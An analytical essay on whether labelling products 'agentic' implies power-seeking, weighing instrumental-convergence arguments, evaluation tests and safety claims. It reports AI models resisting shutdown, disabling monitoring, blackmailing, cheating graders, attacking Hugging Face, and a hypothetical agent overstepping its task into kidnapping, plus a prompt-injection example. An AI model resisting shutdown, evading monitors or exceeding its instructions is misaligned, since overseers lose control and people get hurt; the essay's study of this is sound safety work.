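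A preliminary study, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, gives the first step a little support. It used simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability to predict scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, and adapting well during a task doesn't show that a model has any goals once the task is over.

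#### Who chooses the target

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares had conflated two senses of "want". A language model that can answer "Which action would get the most *X*?" will adapt its answer as obstacles appear. If it is connected to tools, it may pursue *X* very persistently, but if the user asks about *Y* instead, it will pursue *Y*. The user can control what such a system wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants.

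Soares argued against a related idea, that a machine could write out a safe plan in advance for people to follow. Even in chess, he said, nobody can list the right moves before the game, because there are too many possible replies. Something has to keep making decisions as events unfold, and we need to be able to trust whatever makes them.

A critic responded that we can ask an AI for one good action at a time. Suppose a company trains an AI for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour's work on how promising it looks. The AI might learn to want its rater's approval for the past hour without caring about the project's result. Training this way could reduce performance somewhat, and nobody in the discussion could say by how much. It also wouldn't remove every danger, since an AI that wants approval has a reason to look better than it is.

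Some people sympathetic to Soares accepted that wants which change with the prompt would be very safe, but said they were still wants. That makes much of the dispute a question about control. A later reviewer of the post listed three ways a capable long-range planner might not be a threat. The planner could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override the task. Its wants could have a form that doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Or people could decline to build it and stay involved in the decisions themselves.

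### Long tasks in 2026

When the discussion took place, agents could do few long tasks, so there was little to observe. There is more to observe now that developers train models on long tasks and reward them for results that a computer can check.

A reward of this kind favours persistence. Obstacles differ across thousands of tasks, so a general skill at getting round them will fail less often than a fixed habit. The reward can also favour cheating, such as deleting a failing test, unless the checker detects it. But the reward usually ends with the task. The model then gets no reward for saving money or passwords for next month, so training doesn't directly encourage goals that extend beyond the task. Such goals could still develop as one of Soares's correlates, but that is a further step in the argument.

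In 2023, Christiano made the more specific prediction that a system which got high reward in many settings would be particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably went with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to satisfy an imagined grader fit this well. They also fit Soares's picture of a system that keeps returning to its target, but his argument doesn't predict what the target would be.

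The evidence on control is mixed. Many of those agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, which suggests that a prompt doesn't settle what an agent pursues. But clearer instructions ended the resistance in Palisade's shutdown test, and OpenAI's ordinary product settings greatly reduced its model's readiness to attack. Instructions and software clearly have a large effect on today's agents, but they don't fully control them.

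Buyers want agents that are both persistent and restrained. A hospital that uses an agent to reschedule appointments would want it to try a second phone number when the first fails, but not to cancel another patient's operation to free a slot. This example gives some support to Gwern's argument and more to Grace's, because the hospital itself would have to deal with the angry patient. A firm that uses an agent to break into its competitors' systems has no such reason to want restraint.

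Developers meet this demand partly through training and partly through the scaffold. The scaffold's restrictions, such as limited tools, required approvals and monitoring, mostly reduce an agent's opportunities without changing what it favours. They also take time, so Amdahl's law applies to them as well. A one-minute approval step hardly matters when the agent's part of the work takes an hour, but it becomes the main delay when that part takes five seconds.

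### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

AI's success at longer tasks won't by itself settle whether markets and training favour this kind of goal-directedness. In the discussion of Soares's post, one sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from a bookshop. He thought AI could probably do this while being no less tool-like than GPT-4. Another participant replied that the sceptic had defined success for the novels but not "tool-like", which was the part they disagreed about.

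A better test would be to interrupt an agent several days into a job and give it a new job that makes the old one impossible. If Christiano is right about such systems, the agent should switch as readily as it would have in the first ten minutes. Agents that kept protecting the old job would be evidence for Soares's view, especially if agents trained on longer tasks did so more.

How an agent handles resources left over from a task, such as unspent budget or a password it no longer needs, would also be informative. Returning them would fit Drexler's limited services. Hiding them for later use that nobody had mentioned would be evidence of a goal that extends beyond the task, provided that the agent did so across many different jobs and its instructions didn't encourage saving.

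A researcher could test how strongly agents are pushed towards coherence by showing an agent with lasting memory a record of its own inconsistent choices, without asking it to do anything about them. Grace's doubts would look stronger if the agent ignored the record, or if it changed but was just as inconsistent on new choices. They would look weaker if the agent reliably made itself more consistent and then began to resist changes to its preferences.

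Sales figures could help test the claim about markets. Gwern's argument implies that firms that remove approval steps will keep winning customers, even after some expensive accidents. If Grace is right, accidents should send buyers back to agents with narrower permissions, at least where the buyers pay for the damage.

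## Inferring danger from the word "agentic"

Arguments about markets and training concern what developers will build over the coming years. A sales page or headline invites a much quicker inference: this product is agentic, so it might seek power. With the two senses marked, the reasoning is that *goal-directed agents* tend to seek power, this product is a *product agent*, and so this product tends to seek power. To connect the premises, we have to add what the label leaves out:

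1. A system that has all seven required properties to a sufficient degree is likely to seek power nobody meant it to have, in a setting where power is useful and within reach.
2. This product has all seven properties to that degree.
3. People are using it in a setting of that kind.
4. So this product is likely to seek power nobody meant it to have.

This version is coherent, but each premise now needs its own support. Thorstad and others dispute the first. The second depends on the product, and the third depends on where somebody installs it. The conclusion is also much weaker than a claim of catastrophe.

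The phrase "to a sufficient degree" has to mean the same thing in both premises. A coding agent that keeps trying until its tests pass is goal-directed to some degree. But if the first premise is true only of something close to a maximiser, this persistence doesn't show that the premise applies to the agent, and the argument has the same problem with "sufficient" that it had with "agentic". This is Grace's objection applied to a single product.

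### How little the label shows

Gartner estimated in June 2025 that about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. If "thousands" means 3,000, that is about 4%, so anyone who assumed that a vendor using the label sold a real agent would have been wrong about 96% of the time. Whether the real agents had goals is a separate question.

The label could still be evidence. Suppose there were 10,000 software vendors and all 130 real ones used the label. A vendor picked at random would have a 1.3% chance of being real, and learning that it used the label would raise that chance to 4.3%. The chance more than triples but stays low because so many other vendors use the label.

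The share of vendors that are real can differ, though, from the share of products that are real or the share of customers who bought from a real vendor. If each of the 130 real vendors had 1,000 customers and each of the other 2,870 had 10, about 82% of the customers would have bought from a real vendor. Probably close to 100% of the systems that frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell as agents are real product agents.

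The inference has two steps, which we can write separately (leaving aside labelled products that have the properties without being product agents):

$$P(\text{properties} \mid \text{label}) = P(\text{product agent} \mid \text{label}) \times P(\text{properties} \mid \text{product agent, label})$$

Agent washing lowers the first factor a lot for an unknown vendor but hardly at all for a frontier developer, so the 4% figure is no reason to worry less about the most capable systems. The risk from those systems depends almost entirely on the second factor, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

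### From "agentic" to convergence in print

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) begins with product agents, language models deployed as "agentic components" that plan, call tools and act with limited human intervention. Its later passage on instrumental convergence is about "capable goal-seeking systems", which *might* develop goals such as self-protection. The heading above that passage omits both "goal-seeking" and "might".

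They try to fill the gap partly by arguing that training can produce a model that runs its own internal search, guided by a criterion the developers didn't choose. Such a search takes up less space than a huge table of responses, works better in varied environments, and suits tasks that need planning. They also cite a game-playing program trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters moved the coin, the program skilfully avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end.

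Their evidence from language models is more mixed than they suggest. They count GPT-4o's hyperbolic discounting of the future as a sign of sophisticated preferences. Economists use the same curve to explain why people abandon their own plans. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. If GPT-4o's choices work like this, they are evidence against stable preferences, the third required property.

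Pierucci and colleagues also acknowledge that clear examples of fully intentional power-seeking were missing, and say this is because systems weren't yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but the absence is equally consistent with the theory being wrong about these systems. The slip weakens the heading more than the paper, because the main proposal, to monitor and sanction groups of agents, doesn't depend on convergence. It draws on experiments in which agents divided up a market while doing their assigned jobs, without any instruction to collude.

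In the abstract of *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) infers danger from the word "agentic" in two sentences. The first reports that "agentic AI" has resisted deactivation, and the second explains this with a theory about "any goal-driven system". Chin later adds the fair qualifications that the theory doesn't mean every AI system will protect itself, and that all the experiments put models in deliberately adversarial situations.

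The results Chin collects show how little the label "agentic" helps predict a model's behavior. In Palisade's shutdown test, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time under the same conditions. All of these models had tools and a task, so all were equally "agentic". Chin concludes that the differences come from how each company trains its models, which seems right but is hard to reconcile with an explanation that covers every goal-driven system. When Palisade later strengthened the wording to say that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions, Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. The clearer instructions that ended the resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's check therefore don't work on every model.

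In some of the tests, researchers also supplied the goal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and then evidence that the model would soon be replaced. o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs, and in under 1% when the researchers left out the strong wording. This is useful evidence of what o1 sometimes does when researchers give it such a goal.

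Anthropic used training to cut the blackmail rate in its own test from 65% to 19%, and its newer models, which are no less agentic, score at or near zero. Chin warns that the same motive will appear in other forms, and cites later tests in which models tampered with code or helped a user commit fraud. But the shared motive is a guess, since helping a user commit fraud doesn't obviously protect the model.

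The bluntest case is an article that the AI Accelerator Institute uses to promote a September 2026 summit for executives. It opens by comparing an agentic system facing shutdown to an employee negotiating a layoff, then moves to what "any goal-driven system" gains by staying on. It also reports that o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. By Chin's account, the figure with that instruction was 7, so the article makes open defiance look about eleven times as common as it was. Its practical advice, that companies should test whether an agent shuts down when told to rather than assume it will, is much better than its opening.

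Drew Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* avoids inferring danger from the word "agentic". It starts from a conversation in which ChatGPT kept ending its answers with cliffhangers, but its thesis is about "sufficiently capable, goal-directed" systems, and it leaves open whether ChatGPT is one. Its weak point is the evidence, because ChatGPT's remark that "optimization pressure" was behind the cliffhangers could just be plausible text.

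The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) mostly describes events. It defines an agent that "goes rogue" as one that acts beyond its task. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also fit a coding agent that tidied a second file without being asked. The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Readers can dispute that finding without deciding what "agent" means.

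### Bengio's definition

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also go from "agentic AI" to self-preservation, but they say what they mean by agency. An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Its agency rests on three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent she is.
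- *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.
- *Intelligence* is having knowledge and being able to learn and reason with it.

Their examples make the second pillar fairly precise. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one that artificially gives a category double weight does. A language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but developers usually then make it goal-directed by training it on instructions and human ratings. Even without that training, a scaffold can produce goal-directed behaviour by adding a goal to the prompt at every turn.

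The argument is then roughly that training may give a system goals its developers didn't intend, and that instrumental convergence gives it reasons to stay switched on and gain control. A system that understood its own training might also notice that it could seize the source of its rewards instead of earning them. Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to a bear that does tricks for fish until it is big enough to take the fish from its trainer's hand. Because people would try to stop this, the system would have reason to hide its intentions from them and, eventually, to disempower them.

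They claim that the danger requires all three pillars, so removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely various answers are, with no preference about what happens next and very few ways to act.

This argument does not equivocate, because "agent" keeps its stated meaning throughout. It also gives critics a definite claim to test. Tarsney likewise defines artificial agents by their goals in the external world and their beliefs about it, and he thinks it far from obvious that a very capable system must be an agent.

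Most agents sold today would meet Bengio and colleagues' definition to some degree, including the one that fixed the leap-year function, so meeting it can't be what makes a system dangerous. The argument depends on how much of each pillar a system has. The case for seizing rewards also describes the optimal policy for an agent that maximises long-term reward, and, as with Turner's theorems, a trained system may be far from optimal. In early 2025 the supporting experiments were mostly staged. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than anything available then, though the agents don't seem to have had aims beyond the test.

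Bengio and colleagues argue that a catastrophe would be so severe that it calls for precaution even when its probability is unknown, and they don't claim to know that probability. People can reasonably disagree with this argument, but the dispute is about how much evidence to require, and it doesn't depend on the word "agentic".

### The label as a warning

There is still a decent case for being wary of the word. If a product really is a product agent, its tools give it some opportunity to do harm, and long tasks require it to work out how to get past obstacles. Autonomy also reduces human oversight, which Mitchell and colleagues consider risky whether or not a system has goals. Bengio and colleagues concede that somebody could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

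Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives the strongest version of the missing argument, which is that training models to act as agents also gives them goals. Early language models mainly learned to predict text, which in practice meant imitating people. Companies wanted agents, so they added training on tasks such as coding and hacking, and this training instils goals based on success. The model comes to "want" to finish its current task, repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and gain capabilities that would make it more successful in general.

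If that is true, being a good product agent is evidence of being a goal-directed one, which supplies the faulty argument's missing step. The attack on Hugging Face strongly supports the first of the three wants. Support for the third, which the power-seeking argument depends on most, is weaker because the agents that collected credentials did so for a group facing the same sort of test.

The inference from the label to danger also depends on how the system was trained, which the label doesn't indicate. It holds best for frontier developers, who train their models heavily on long tasks, and not at all for a vendor that has renamed an old script. So the label is a good reason to ask questions. A hospital that asks them about a harmless product loses perhaps an afternoon, but it could lose far more by banning the product because of one adjective.

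### Questions to ask about a product

These questions would replace the label with an assessment:

| Question | What it checks | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model choose the steps, and did its developer train it on long tasks? | Whether the label is true, and whether the training argument applies | Yes to both |
| What can it change, spend or reach, including indirectly? | Capability with opportunity | Money, credentials or its own permissions |
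| What does it do when the approved route is blocked? | Search for means | It tries routes that nobody approved |
| Does it favour the same unrequested outcome under different instructions, memory and scaffolds? | Preferences and their stability | Yes, across many jobs |
| What does it do with leftover money or access? | Large or long goals | It keeps them for later without being asked |
| Does it act differently when it has evidence that somebody will retrain it or switch it off? | A model of its situation | It hides work or makes copies |
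| Does it stop when told to, even if the job then fails? | Constraints | Only sometimes |

A vendor can answer the first two from its own records, but the rest need experiments. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives an idea of the scale, with 168 runs per model on tasks designed to reveal behaviour such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. For brevity, it also counts some related shortcuts as "instrumentally convergent" behaviour, though it acknowledges that they may not strictly fall under the instrumental convergence thesis. Quoting its overall rate as a rate of power-seeking would therefore repeat the mistake of inferring danger from a label. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) suspects that the term has always been too unclear to predict much, which is another reason to report the behaviour itself.

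If an agent never resisted shutdown in 168 independent runs, its true rate of resistance under those conditions could still be as high as about 1.8%, based on the standard 95% upper bound of roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At that rate, an agent that received 1,000 shutdown requests a day under similar conditions might resist about 18 of them.

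## Inferring safety from ordinary software

An engineer who has written a working agent loop in an afternoon, and can read every line of it, may reasonably doubt that a model, a loop and some tools could be dangerous. The crudest argument for this doubt is that such systems have no goals. People with better arguments accept that the product pursues something and give reasons to think the pursuit is harmless.

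One reason for this inference is that people can inspect the code. They can check which tools the scaffold offers and when it stops, and they will find no module that could contain a hidden goal. Another is that the system's goals come from outside it and last only until the task ends. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people mostly set the goals of today's AI agents, as a passenger sets the destination of a driverless car, and the system chooses only subgoals and plans. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, describe critics who go further and deny that systems built on language models have any goal-directedness apart from their prompts.

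Both points are true of many products, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about subgoals, so the only freedom it requires is that a system can choose its own subgoals. Some jobs also have no fixed end. An agent told to "keep our customers happy" could run for years, unlike one told to book a flight to Lisbon, which is done when the airline confirms.

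### Goals in plain English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave a more careful argument for reassurance in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They describe a *language agent* as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day canvassing his neighbours. Anyone who opens his file can read his goals and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that the argument works whether he really has beliefs and desires or only behaves as though he did.

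Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with programs that learn from a numerical reward. Researchers tried to teach one such program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but kept collecting keys when it had far more than it could use. A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or that keys are only for opening chests. Given the instruction about keys, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect the agent to collect no more than it needs.

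They then revised Carlsmith's estimates of the risk, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. They expected language agents to reduce two of his probabilities "very substantially" and one moderately, and they tried two ways of turning those words into numbers:

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
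| Some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40 only because of how "very substantially" and "moderately" are interpreted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the results as illustrations, and they are best read that way.

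The common-sense part of the argument has held up fairly well. Current models rarely misunderstand a request as badly as the Lego program did. But the small language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes sometimes fetched a useless key despite having a clear goal.

A bigger problem is that the contrast with reward-trained programs has largely disappeared. Developers now train the language models inside agents with rewards for finishing long tasks, so the sentence in the file is no longer the only likely source of a goal. Goldstein has since made a similar point himself. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Salib and Goldstein attribute the human-like behaviour of early language models to imitation of human text, and warn that models trained to get correct answers may "swerve back" towards the stranger behaviour that earlier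 writers feared.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did consider in their 2023 paper whether the model might have goals of its own. They imagined a future GPT-10 that planned a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly served its own goals. They thought this unlikely because nobody would tell the model that its words were controlling an agent, and because it would have to store any long-term scheme in a memory that people could read. But developers of today's products do tell the model this, since each run begins with a description of its tools.

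Their point about readable memory is stronger. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face largely because the agents had written so much down, though nobody read it in time to stop them. Written reasoning can also omit the real cause of a decision. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer that a hint in the prompt had suggested, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not see the effect, which is mildly reassuring, though only about that model.

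### Parts and wholes

Gardner and Baulin describe language models as machines for transforming tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. They regard words such as "goals" and "beliefs" as a human gloss on this arithmetic. The description is accurate, but it applies equally to every language model. Suppose a company tries two models in the same scaffold. As a result of training, one stops when a user cancels a job, and the other tends to look for a way around the cancellation. The models could have the same number and arrangement of parameters and differ only in the parameters' values. A description of their components would then be the same for both, so it couldn't show which one the company has.

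If a system couldn't have goals because its parts have none, humans couldn't have goals either. Chai and Railton argue that agency evolved from components that had none. They point out that a single nerve cell has little more agency than a motion-sensitive light switch, because it only gives one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. This doesn't show that any particular product has a goal, but it means we have to look at how the whole product behaves.

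A system can pursue an outcome even when the model inside it does not. Imagine a model that only answers questions, as accurately as it can. Every hour, a scaffold prompts it for the available action that would most increase a shop's sales, then carries out the answer. The model would answer a question about lowering sales just as readily. But if the owner closes the advertising account, the next answer will be a way to sell without advertising, perhaps by emailing old customers. If she then blocks the emails, the model will give another method, so the system as a whole keeps working around obstacles to higher sales.

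As Christiano told Soares, the owner of such a system can redirect it by changing the question. But the model's indifference does not protect her while the question stays the same. The most accurate answer might one day be to stop her from turning the program off, and the model could give that answer without caring about its survival.

Owners may also make such a system more dangerous gradually. Each time it gets stuck, they have a reason to give it another tool or a little more freedom, and eventually it could have a great deal of power even though no one trained a model with goals. They can stop at any point, for example by having the scaffold accept only certain kinds of action.

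### What reading the code can establish

Code gives assurance when it enforces a limit regardless of what the model writes. Suppose a shop's email agent can issue refunds only through a function that rejects any refund above $40 and stops working after 50 refunds a night. The agent then can't refund more than $2,000 a night through that function, whether it is careless, hijacked or scheming, so establishing this limit doesn't require understanding the agent's goals.

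However, the guarantee covers only that function. The shop could still lose money if the agent can also edit the price list, or if it emails a member of staff and persuades him to make a payment. The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A scaffold that stops after 50 turns firmly limits one run, but it hardly limits the total work if the agent has a tool for scheduling more runs.

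Reading the scaffold reveals almost nothing about what the model tends to do within its permissions. An engineer can study the line that calls the model without learning whether the model will delete a failing test or leave complaints out of a summary. Those tendencies depend on the trained parameters, which no one can read like code. To illustrate the scale, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) estimate in *Transforming Agency* that a person doing the arithmetic of GPT-3, a model from 2020, by hand for 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to produce one short summary of an essay.

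When an engineer says she has read all the code, this is usually true of the scaffold. Her reading supports conclusions about permissions and stopping rules, but she would need experiments to support conclusions about the model's dispositions.

### Philosophers who deny that language models are agents

Some philosophers deny that language models are agents. Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual. It must have its own norms, which arise from what it needs to keep going. And it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A patient whom a nurse is moving does not meet this condition.

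A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually rebuilds it, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it steers accordingly. A language model fails the first two, because people build and maintain it and its standards come from training. It partly fails the third, because it responds to prompts, though Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a scaffold brings it closer to meeting this condition. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Gardner and Baulin similarly distinguish "agentic" systems, which give an impression of agency, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves and are so far all biological.

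Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define an agent as something that things can be "up to", as it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off a table. They deliberately don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. In their account, what an agent does depends on its history, abilities and surroundings, and it forms new goals as it goes along. For example, some octopuses have learned to hunt with certain fish, and may then start looking for those fish when they go hunting.

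Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that, by this standard, the residents of Smallville could count as genuine agents within their simulation. They think Coscientist, a language-model system that carried out chemical reactions in a real laboratory, is still more of a tool than an agent.

These may be good accounts of what agency is, but the power-seeking argument doesn't need all of their conditions:

| Condition | Does the power-seeking argument need it? |
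|---|---|
| Produces and maintains itself | No. A machine that people built can have a use for staying on |
| Has norms that arise from its own survival | No. It needs preferences, which can come from anywhere |
| Is the source of its interactions | Partly. It must choose actions, but a prompt can start it off |
| Forms new goals from its own history | Partly. It must find new means, but it can keep the same final goal |

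Self-maintenance is the clearest example of a trait that Bostrom's argument about self-preservation doesn't require. A bacterium has to maintain itself or it will fall apart, but the argument applies to machines with no such need. Nor does a machine have to choose its own goal for the argument to apply, since the sand-counting machine in Bostrom's example didn't choose its goal.

The octopus is a closer match for the argument because it adopts a new goal, looking for fish, to help with an old one, catching prey. An AI that began collecting passwords because they helped with its assigned task would be doing something similar. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account therefore overlaps with the search for unrequested means, although they were trying to explain individuality.

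Neither pair of philosophers infers that language models are safe. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss the models as mere statistics tend to overlook what they can do, including the risks. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think we should keep fail-safes in place for a system that is merely agent-like, because we can't trust it as we might trust a responsible person. So if a product isn't an agent, they see that as a reason to check it more carefully.

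### Harm without goals

Software can do serious damage without favouring any outcome. A person can ignore a wrong answer in a chat, but an agent working alone may build on it. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that gets 98% of a cake recipe right but leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. An agent that confused a test database with a live one could likewise delete years of records by mistake.

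In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in an accident with ordinary software. The program had no language model and no goals, and Knight's engineers could have read every line of it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight trading servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated an old function that the firm had stopped using. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but engineers had moved the counter years earlier without retesting the function, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some four million trades.

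An attacker can also hijack an agent that has no goals of its own, because he only needs it to follow instructions. Writing the agent's goal in plain English makes it easy for the owner to read, but an attacker can also write instructions in plain English. For example, he might email the shop and tell its agent to forward him the customer list. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked why it didn't discuss such attacks. Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a somewhat similar design, and his solutions had significant drawbacks.

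Small error rates matter more when many copies of an agent are running. If an email agent mishandles one message in a thousand, a shop that gets 100 messages a night will have a mistake about every ten nights. Ten thousand such shops will have about 1,000 mistakes a night. Since the copies share a model, they may also share flaws, so an unusual message that one copy mishandles could cause all of them to fail on the same night.

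In cases of misuse, a person supplies the goal. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, served its makers' aims and had none of its own. A human user can bring large, lasting goals and a good understanding of who might interfere, while the software adds skill and speed. Together they could have all seven required properties even if the software had only one or two.

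Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimates leave out misuse. Kirk-Giannini confirms this in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a reply to Inchul Yum, who had argued that making AI systems easier to control would do more harm than good because it would also make them more useful to criminals. Kirk-Giannini answers that we should count only the difference that better control makes, because surveillance software, for example, will improve with or without it. That is the right comparison, but nobody has measured how much harm there would be in each case. Even if the chance of losing control were only 0.05%, the chance of a catastrophe involving AI could be much higher because of misuse.

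### Where misuse becomes loss of control

Suppose a gang asks an agent to plan a kidnapping. They tell it to keep the project secret and to show them the plan before doing anything. The agent can't tell whether its plan would work, so it arranges a rehearsal. It uses a forged email to lure a stranger to a meeting, hires a driver, and tells the driver that the locked room at the destination is part of a surprise party. Then it reports that the plan is feasible. The gang loses its nerve, shuts the agent down and deletes the logs, without learning that the stranger is in the locked room.

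The gang misused the agent and also lost control of it. The gang had asked for secrecy and a plan, and the agent added a victim nobody had chosen. This could have happened even if the agent's only goal was a plan that worked. A user planning a real surprise party might have been delighted by the same initiative.

A less dramatic case is closer to ordinary negligence. A financial firm tells an agent to make money using only the funds allotted to it, but doesn't tell it to obey the law. The agent finds that it can profit within these instructions by trading just ahead of the firm's own customers. Staff review the trades each day, but they check only for losses and don't ask where the profits come from.

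A user might instruct an agent to choose its own goals. If it did, those goals would be its own even though they came from a prompt. Knowing that a goal began with a prompt can help a court decide whom to blame, but it doesn't help much in predicting how far the system will go to achieve it.

### What would justify a claim of safety

A vendor could replace "it's only software" with a narrower claim that others can check. For the shop's email agent, the claim might be that it can pay out at most $2,000 a night, that it can write only to existing customers, and that it stopped when told to in all 300 trials. By the same rule of thumb, 300 independent trials without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 1% in similar conditions. The trials should include hostile emails and blocked routes, because an agent that behaves well in routine conditions may not do so in these.

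Vendors can also add a check on each action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having an older, better-understood model grade every plan for danger, or letting the agent act only if ten copies of its model recommend the same plan. A different model would probably be a better check, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same errors. If each copy had a 10% chance of recommending a harmful plan, and their errors were independent, all ten would recommend it once in ten billion times. But if a flaw in their training caused the error, all ten might recommend the plan nearly 10% of the time.

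To show that the power-seeking argument doesn't apply to a product, a vendor needs good evidence that at least one of the seven required properties is missing. Opportunity is the easiest to rule out, because it depends largely on permissions. Showing that a model has no lasting preferences is much harder, and a vendor who can't do it should say so. Even with good evidence that a property is missing, accidents like Knight Capital's could still happen, so the limits on spending and access would still be useful.

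Any such claim applies to one model with one set of tools, as do the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed. If the shop's owner switches to a newer model, the $2,000 limit will still hold, because the scaffold enforces it. But the 300 trials tested the old model, so she will have to run them again.
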